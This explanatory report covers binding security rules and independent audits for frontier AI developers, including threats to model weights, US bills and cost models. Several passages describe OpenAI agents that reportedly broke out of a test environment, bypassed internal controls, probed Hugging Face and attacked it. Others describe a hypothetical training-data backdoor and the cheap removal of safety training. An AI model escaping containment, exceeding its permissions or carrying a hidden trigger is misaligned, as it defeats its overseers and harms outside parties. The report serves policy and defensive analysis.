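# Binding security requirements and independent audits for frontier AI developers

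## What is protected, from whom, and what an audit is

Binding security requirements for frontier AI developers are government rules that require the companies training the most capable AI models to protect those models to a set standard. In an independent audit, people from outside a company examine its systems and records to determine whether it complies, and report what they find. Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning that their models are at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most of what these companies do about risk is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of those practices into legal requirements.

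### What a developer holds

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these weights, which end up holding what the model has learned. Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into them. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the file avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training begins) and computing power to run the model. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or less than seven dollars for a million words.

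The size of the weights file helps the developer defend it a little, since terabytes of data are hard to move out of a building unnoticed. But customers expect to use the model at any hour, so the developer cannot keep the weights offline.

The code and methods used to develop a model are worth stealing separately from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Stolen weights give a thief a working system at once. Using a stolen training method takes chips, data and engineers, but the thief can apply it to every model built afterwards. Methods are also harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, slides and researchers' heads, while weights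 can be kept on a few closely watched servers. Experts at a workshop the paper drew on said that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call.

Developers also hold models that the public has never used. A company may keep a model for internal work because it considers it too dangerous to sell, or it may give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions. All these models are kept on computing clusters, which are large groups of specialized chips in data centers. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 would have taken a single GPU thousands of years. An intruder who controls a cluster can copy or alter the weights on it, or run the model at the owner's expense.

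### Why nobody can undo a theft

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it cannot get the copy back, because the thief can duplicate the file and keep it on machines the developer will never find. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

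Most of a developer's safeguards are lost when its model is copied, and some were never in the model file to begin with. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but it cannot do this for a copy on somebody else's computer. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, after finding use that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees.

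Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training their models to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that did this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing; in another, about a hundred examples were enough. Those models are far weaker than today's and the prices are out of date, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted model at scale.

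Some developers publish their models' weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit the practice. RAND notes that there is no point in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. A duty to prevent the theft of weights therefore concerns the models that developers keep closed.

### Four threats

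RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, mostly against other kinds of target. Developers also need to protect assets besides weights and guard against threats other than outside thieves.

Theft by criminals or states is the most obvious threat. A criminal group might want a model to sell or to use for fraud, and a foreign government might want to save itself years of research. Suppose an intelligence service plants a doctored charging cable on an engineer's desk. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. From the engineer's laptop, the intruders move to the servers that hold the model's weights and copy the weights out over several weeks.

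Sabotage corrupts the weights without removing them. For example, an intruder could add a few thousand doctored documents to the training data. The finished model would work normally, except that it would write code with a hidden flaw whenever a user mentioned a certain brand of industrial controller. The developer's customers would then spread the flawed code. RAND studied only theft and copying, so a developer could in principle score well on its five-level scale of weight security and still be vulnerable to tampering.

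Insiders already have access that an outsider would have to gain. For example, an employee who works legitimately with an unreleased model could, for money, use it to look for weaknesses in a bank's software. This might not trigger an alarm, because the login is genuine. The 32 experts RAND interviewed differed widely on how feasible bribery, extortion and planted job candidates are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

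The newest threat comes from the models themselves. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by running commands or opening network connections, and it may enter systems without authorization. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenses against intruders are of limited use here because the agent starts inside the developer's own systems. Containment matters more, which means limiting what a running model can connect to and recording what it does.

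### Security and safety

Security is protection against unauthorized acts, such as copying or altering a model's weights or getting into the building. Safety concerns the harm a model may do through its own behavior or through customers' use of it. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a drug, that is a safety failure, even though nobody has tampered with the weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a detailed proposal for audits, recommends that auditors look at both. The risks it lists include intentional misuse, unintended system behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Theft and sabotage fall under information security. Runaway agents are harder to classify. They would count as unintended behavior in this scheme, because no human meant them to act as they did, but much of the remedy is ordinary security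 work, such as isolating networks and narrowing permissions. The two fields also depend on each other. For example, a refusal that the developer has trained into a model protects the public only as long as nobody else has a copy and can train the refusal out.

### Promises, evaluations and audits

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that such commitments are not legally binding, and they see no assurance that a company will keep them when they conflict with its commercial interests. A binding duty is one that a public authority or a court can enforce, though its wording may be identical to that of a voluntary commitment.

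The American electricity grid has operated under both voluntary and binding reliability rules. In 1965, a power failure cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council, oversaw the voluntary measures that followed, but some companies did not fully follow them and the council could not force them to. The council itself asked for that power, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

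Binding requirements and independent audits can exist without each other. A legislature can impose security requirements but let each company certify its own compliance, and a company can volunteer for an audit that no law requires.

An audit differs from a model evaluation, in which testers give the model questions or tasks to measure what it can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For frontier developers, they add that the auditor must come from outside the company and have deep access to non-public information. According to them, the outside assessments that existed at the end of 2025 dealt mainly with what models can do, and comparatively little with how the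 companies govern risk.

An invented case makes the difference easier to see. A company announces that only 40 people can reach its weights.

Customers and journalists can hold the company to the promise in its announcement. But the announcement does not show that the number is right or define "reach", and the company can still raise the number to 60 next month. A law with the same 40-person limit would add a penalty for exceeding it, but would not show whether the company had done so.

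A model evaluation would not test the claim. Testers might discover that the model can plan a cyberattack from start to finish, and could do so through the ordinary customer interface without meeting anyone from the company. Their result would bear on how much the limit matters, because a dangerous model should be guarded more closely, but it would provide no evidence about the number itself.

An auditor would ask for the access list and then check which accounts have opened the files in the past year, who can add names to the list, and whether other copies exist. The auditor might also commission a penetration test, an authorized attack on the company's systems, starting from the account of an employee who is not on the list. Suppose the list does contain exactly 40 names, but 15 administrators could add themselves within a minute and a forgotten backup sits on a research server open to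 300 staff. The company's announcement would then be false, even though the company made it in good faith. Both problems are plausible, because the attack routes that RAND catalogued include less secure extra copies of sensitive data and ways for someone with very little access to gain more.

The auditor also has to compare the number of people with a standard. Whether 40 is few enough depends on that standard, which may require something else, such as that no single employee can copy the weights alone. The company could then be correct that the number is 40 and still fail the audit.

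Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. The same proposal sorts audits by depth into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception.

Without a public audit, outsiders have to rely on much weaker evidence. For example, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The report cites two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

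### The parts of a regulatory system

Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other industries, and found that all of them had security requirements, verification, enforcement, and a leading body with the capacity to do its work. Companies complied less where one of these was weak. For frontier AI, dividing the system into more than these four parts is useful.

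The first component is legal force, meaning a statute, existing power or contract that entitles the government to make demands. Without it, the limit of 40 people is only a promise. Coverage determines which companies and models the duty applies to. The requirements specify what those companies must do, and may name a particular control or only a result, such as withstanding a certain class of attacker. Verification determines whether a company has met the requirements, and it needs auditors skilled enough to find the forgotten backup and independent enough to report it. Sanctions give the company a reason to fix what the auditors find. Finally, a public body must approve the standard, supervise the auditors, read their reports and decide when a failing calls for a penalty.

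## Why a government might compel security instead of relying on developers

A company whose best model is stolen loses some business, but other people may suffer much greater harm. If a criminal uses the stolen copy to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer, although they had no say in how well the company guarded its servers. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than is best for society, even if its managers are honest and competent.

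Mitch and colleagues found the same reasoning behind existing American security regimes in other industries. The federal agencies and industry groups behind those regimes acted because they thought market forces alone were not producing adequate safeguards. One concern was the more than 89 million people who live or work within two miles of a chemical plant. Mitch and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Lei Zhou, who added externalities to an existing model of how much a company should spend on security.

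### A worked example

Suppose a company spends s on security in a year, the chance of a serious breach that year is p(s), and a breach would cost the company L. The company does best by choosing the s that minimizes

s + p(s)L.

If a breach would also cost outsiders E, the best amount for society is the s that minimizes s + p(s)(L + E).

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a company that spends s million dollars on security has a p(s) = 0.2·exp(−s/50) chance of a breach. The chance is 20% with no spending and halves with about every $35 million spent. If a breach would lose the company L million dollars, it should keep spending until the last million reduces its expected loss by exactly one million. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 50·ln(L/250), which leaves a 50/L chance of a breach. To find the best spending for society, replace L with L + E, where E is the loss to everyone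 else.

| Loss that the spender counts | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $104 million | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | $184 million | 0.5% |
| $25 billion | $230 million | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | $265 million | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.05% |

Suppose a security breach would cause $100 billion in total losses, of which the company would bear $2 billion. The company would spend about $104 million on security, while the best amount for society would be about $300 million. Spending the extra $196 million would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $49 million, so it would not make financial sense for the company. But it would reduce the total expected loss from $2.5 billion to $50 million.

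Nobody knows the real value of E, so a regulator would have to guess. Mitch and colleagues point out that, unlike in nuclear or electric power, there is little precedent to show how a private company's security lapse could do great harm to society. Suppose the regulator requires $300 million of spending because it believes the total loss would be $100 billion, when it would really be $10 billion. The company then overspends by about $115 million to prevent $45 million of expected losses, a net waste of about $70 million. If the regulator instead believes the loss would be $10 billion when it would really be $100 billion, society saves about $115 million on security but takes on $450 million of extra expected losses, a net loss of about $335 million. On this curve, guessing too low costs almost five times as much as guessing too high.

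The weakest part of the example is the curve, which implies that more money always buys more security. A company may be unable to buy enough security against the strongest attackers at any price. In explaining why it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgment that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. An order to reach that level would probably fail unless the government also helped developers meet it.

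A thief who fails at one developer can try another with a similar model, so the public's safety depends on the developer with the weakest security. The formula also leaves out lawsuits, which would move part of E back onto the company. A strict liability law could in principle close much of the gap without security rules, but a victim would have to prove that a particular attack came from a particular stolen copy, and the company might go bankrupt long before it had paid for $98 billion of damage.

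### Losing ground to a rival

The formula also leaves out competitors. Suppose stricter isolation of the research network would delay a company's next model by two months, and a rival would take $400 million of business in the meantime (again an invented figure). Managers who cared about outsiders and would willingly pay the extra $196 million might still refuse to lose the customers. If a rule makes both companies do the same work, neither gains customers from the other's delay.

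Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a desire not to slow progress. They argue that common requirements can reduce the pressure to move quickly if companies trust that their peers must meet them too. This is a reason to have audits as well as rules, since companies that comply will want to know that their competitors do too.

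### How voluntary promises have held

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven covered the security of model weights, but only eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks were among the four without such conditions.

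In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The company removed that pledge on February 24, 2026. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

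Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's discretion in a close race against a careless rival, where the argument about lost ground predicts trouble.

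In an earlier and less noticed revision, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for protecting the weights of its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced that it had activated these protections on May 22, eight days later. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access to a model by bypassing its safeguards than through a theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights anyway. These may be good reasons, but the company was able to lower its own standard just before it had to meet it, without needing any public authority to agree.

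The promises did have some effect. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents. These claims are the company's assessment of its own work, but it also admits what failed. Anthropic had hoped that if a model crossed a danger threshold, this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one.

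Anthropic concludes in its current policy that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the whole industry. The company has an interest in this outcome, because rules that bind its competitors would protect it from being undercut. But the risk of being undercut is the problem the policy describes, so the company's interest does not count against the argument.

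### Thefts and intrusions

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by an insider. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. During the same period, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he then began to set up his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also alleged that an intern had used Ding's identification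 card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison for the trade-secret counts. The sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese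 entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding did not take model weights, and one case cannot show how common theft is, especially since undetected thefts never reach court. But the case does show that an employee of one of the world's richest technology companies could keep taking its secrets for almost a year. The criminal case against him came long after the files were gone and did not address how Google had guarded them.

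In late July 2026, three researchers in India got into some OpenAI users' accounts in less than three days with help from Anthropic's Claude models. Some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees and had links to internal email, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The researchers were seeking a bug bounty, which companies pay to outsiders who report weaknesses. One of them estimated that the job would have taken him two or three months without AI.

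Access to a colleague's email is much less serious than access to the weights, but the speed matters more because it suggests that attacks are becoming easier. Suppose better tools for attackers halve the effect of each dollar of defense in the worked example, so that 100 replaces 50 in the formula for p(s). The company would raise its spending from $104 million to about $139 million and still accept a 5% chance of a breach, twice as high as before. The best amount for society would rise from $300 million to about $530 million. Easier attacks would therefore widen the gap between what the company spends and what would be best for society.

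### When the intruder is the developer's own agent

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and acted together in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

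On May 13, before the July attack, OpenAI agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for a way in, although they saw no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI's August incident report disclosed the theft of one user's credential, but an independent researcher in Germany discovered the wider probing. Outsiders have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had made them public.

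Before these incidents, a security requirement for AI developers would mainly have meant keeping thieves out. The events of 2026 made it natural to require containing AI agents as well, partly because defenses against intruders do little about an agent that starts inside. Under its current policy, Anthropic treats its AI systems, like its staff, as possible insider threats. It plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behavior by either. Some controls serve both purposes. A strict limit on outgoing connections, for example, obstructs both a spy copying weights and an agent trying to reach another company's servers.

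Another reason is that a developer probably has less commercial interest in containing its agents than in guarding its weights. When a thief takes the weights, the developer loses something of its own. When one of its agents breaks into Hugging Face, the developer may suffer embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but others bear the direct damage. In the terms of the worked example, L is then small and E is nearly the whole loss.

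The attack in July came two months after the probing in May, and OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response. The German researcher believes that catching the behavior in May could have prevented the attack, though nobody can test that. An annual independent audit might also have missed the signals, but it could have checked whether anyone at OpenAI was watching for them.

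On September 16, twenty organizations asked the leaders of the US Senate to require independent audits and compliance with standards set by the government. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they cited the summer's incidents and complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can see whether companies follow even their own commitments.

### The case against compulsion

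*Developers already guard their property.* A frontier model is among the most valuable things its developer owns, and the developer employs people who understand it better than any civil servant does. The table gives this objection some support, because a company that stood to lose $50 billion from a breach instead of $2 billion would spend $265 million on security unprompted. That is only $35 million less than the best amount for society, and a clumsy rule could easily waste more than the difference. Governments do write clumsy rules. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer considered it relevant.

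The objection overstates how much a developer would lose if its model were stolen. A model may be worth $50 billion to its developer, but a thief only copies it, so the developer keeps its customers and computing power. A foreign intelligence service may also never compete with it for business. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which suggests that self-interest has not produced protection against the most capable states. A company's interest in protecting its own property also gives it no reason to stop an AI agent from damaging someone else's. The objection is still a reason to keep the rules up to date, since an outdated requirement can become useless while companies go on paying to meet it.

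One objection is that rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. Security does slow research, because staff who cannot see each other's work repeat it and every extra approval takes time. Mitch and colleagues accept that strict requirements could slow even rich developers and give an advantage to competitors in China that face no such rules. The objection also has political weight. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading developers had supported a slower pace, President Trump answered that strongly implemented regulation would drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

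Theft, however, also reduces a country's lead. A document that Ding circulated for his Chinese company said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Security helps in the race if it preserves more of the lead than it loses through delay. If American developers were eight months ahead, a theft would erase the whole lead, and strict controls would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%, the controls would save 1.2 months of lead on average. They would therefore help as long as they delayed development by less than about five weeks. If a theft would erase only half the lead, the limit would fall to about two and a half weeks.

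These figures are also invented, and real figures for the delay are hard to find. Anthropic reports that it implemented its current safeguards without an unreasonable burden on its operations, but it doubts that it could do the same at higher security levels. The objection is therefore weak against moderate requirements but much stronger against the most demanding ones. A government could still accept some delay to prevent harm to the public, but it should then give that as its reason for the rule and not promise that security pays for itself.

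*The costs favor large companies.* An extra $196 million a year is affordable for a company with tens of billions in revenue but would bankrupt a small one. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep new competitors out of the market. Legislators can solve much of this problem by exempting small developers, but an exempt developer with a dangerous model would be an attractive target for attackers. Public help with the cost would be better in that case, because a dangerous model needs protection whatever the size of the company that made it.

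*Open-weight models are close behind.* If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, a theft brings the danger forward by only those months. The Chinese company Moonshot acknowledges that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it claims K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reports. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used them to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged its analysis as an attempted attack.

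A short lag reduces the value of preventing theft but does not eliminate it. Suppose the $100 billion of damage in the worked example would build up evenly over two years, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. Only the first quarter of the damage, $25 billion, would then be due to the theft. The best level of spending for society would fall from $300 million to $230 million, which is still more than twice what the company would choose. This assumes that the lag is the same for every ability. Moonshot's own comparison suggests that it is not, so a stolen model might be barely ahead of public models at writing software but well ahead at something more dangerous. The lag also does not reduce the need to contain agents, because releasing an open model months after an agent breaks into a system does not repair that system.

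## How the US federal government could make requirements binding

A federal agency can compel better security by using a statute that allows it to give orders, or by withholding something a company wants, such as a contract or a license, until the company accepts its terms. Mitch and colleagues found both methods in the American security regimes they studied, and drew on those regimes to design four possible approaches for frontier AI.

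### RAND's four models

The researchers reviewed existing literature and seven security regimes (though they list eight), ranging from nuclear power to payment cards. Between January and March 2025, they also held 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. A new administration was taking office at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part. Relatively few interviewees were current employees of AI developers.

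Their strictest approach is a set of government-enforced standards. Congress would pass a law covering every developer of high-risk general-purpose models, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models by agreement with developers, would become a regulator and enforce the rules. Developers would register their models and submit security plans. Officials would inspect their sites, and government hackers would try to break into the systems of the riskiest developers.

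Under a milder approach, the government would authorize a developer's models for federal use only if the developer met a security standard. This would not require a new law. The White House budget office would set the policy and put it into the government's purchasing rules. An outside assessor would examine each developer before authorization and periodically afterwards.

Under industry-led certification, a consortium of developers would set the standards. Outside auditors would assess members, and the consortium would list those that passed in a public register. Joining would be voluntary, but the consortium could suspend members or revoke their certificates.

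The least demanding approach is self-regulation with government help. Each company would decide how to protect its own models. Officials would share intelligence about attackers and help write technical standards. They could also give developers access to government programs for penetration testing and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues rated the four models as follows:

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
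|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Little public data exists on how well companies under the existing regimes protect themselves, so the researchers could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security. They had more evidence about incentives. Government standards score highest because a covered company cannot opt out. A consortium has to keep its standards mild enough to attract members and has few ways to penalize them. Consortia wrote the standards for the electricity grid and for payment cards, but Mitch and colleagues found that enforcing both depended on powers that came from government. They also cite a review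 that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the best practices of a leading standards organization.

The high rating for government standards also holds only if the law stays in force. The statutory authority for the federal chemical plant security program expired in 2023, so the agency that ran it can no longer enforce its standards. A chemical company that had invested in security only because the law required it could then stop. An AI statute with an expiry date would carry the same risk.

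Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one model for all circumstances. They think a government that expects catastrophic harm from frontier AI may be justified in imposing strict standards, while one with a more moderate view of the risk might prefer one of the lighter models. The strict model is easier to run for frontier AI than its counterparts are in other industries, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator could get to know each of them. Some American regimes have to supervise thousands of organizations.

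### An act of Congress

Only a statute can bind every frontier developer in the country, including one that sells nothing to the government and never exports its models. As of December 1, 2026, several bills were before Congress, but none had become law.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other cosponsors. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which developers now do voluntarily, and to comply with them. Each framework would have to cover, among other things, how the company uses cybersecurity to prevent unauthorized changes to or transfers of its unpublished model weights. This requirement covers theft and sabotage of the weights but does not mention training methods, which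 a thief could also use.

The Commerce Department would determine how strict the duty is, because the bill does not specify what kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would have to review them every year. A developer could promise more than the minimum and later withdraw the promise, as long as it published a justification within 30 days. Even under this bill, Anthropic could therefore have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, unless the minimum had required protection against sophisticated insiders.

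Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. For example, if the framework limited access to the model weights to 40 people, the auditor would check whether more than 40 had access, but would not have to decide whether 40 was too many. For the largest developers, a licensed independent verification organization would also judge whether the framework and the developer's practices were adequate. It would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

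The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model needs less security to pass. In the previous section's example, the company spent $104 million a year on security and left society with an expected loss of $2.5 billion. If its model brought $20 billion of benefits a year, it would pass the test, even though spending another $196 million on security would reduce the expected loss by $2.45 billion. Commerce could correct this by setting strict minimum requirements, but the bill does not oblige it to.

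The system would also take time to start. Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027. Commerce would have until late August to write its rules, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The largest developers would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after Commerce first licensed one with room for a client. Even if Commerce issued that license on the day its rules were due, a developer could wait until August 2028 to hire the organization, and the first report might not arrive until February 2029. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the verification requirement would never take effect.

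The bill is less specific about runaway agents than about stolen weights. Developers would have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of learning of it, as they would a theft. Their frameworks would also have to manage the risk of a model evading control and causing a catastrophe. But the bill does not require developers to isolate their test environments or restrict what an agent can connect to. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

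The American AI Security Act would rely on government testers instead of private auditors. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

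Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has unusual expertise, but its review would mainly be a model evaluation and might reveal little about how well the developer protects its models. A review before release may also come too late, because a thief can copy a model during development and an agent can escape during a test. If the government failed to complete the review on time, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would turn a mandatory review into little more than a waiting period.

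Other proposals contain parts of a security regime:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous incidents to Commerce within seven days. These include theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would also have to report incidents.
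- Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reports of material safety and security incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as a framework, which a member of Congress would still have to turn into a bill.
- A House AI bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the measures that protect model weights, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

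Incident reports are useful to a regulator, but they arrive after the damage, and only if the developer notices it. The ability to shut a model down wouldn't stop a stolen copy, because the developer can switch off only its own servers. An audit by the Government Accountability Office could uncover weaknesses before an attack, but the law would still have to require the developer to fix them.

### The prospects of the bills

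The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. They split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

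Outside audits may be among the easier requirements to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said at the conference where Obernolte spoke that both the large developers and safety advocates had supported third-party auditing and disclosure. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

The November midterm elections then changed the politics of the bill, because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, leave stricter state laws in place, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

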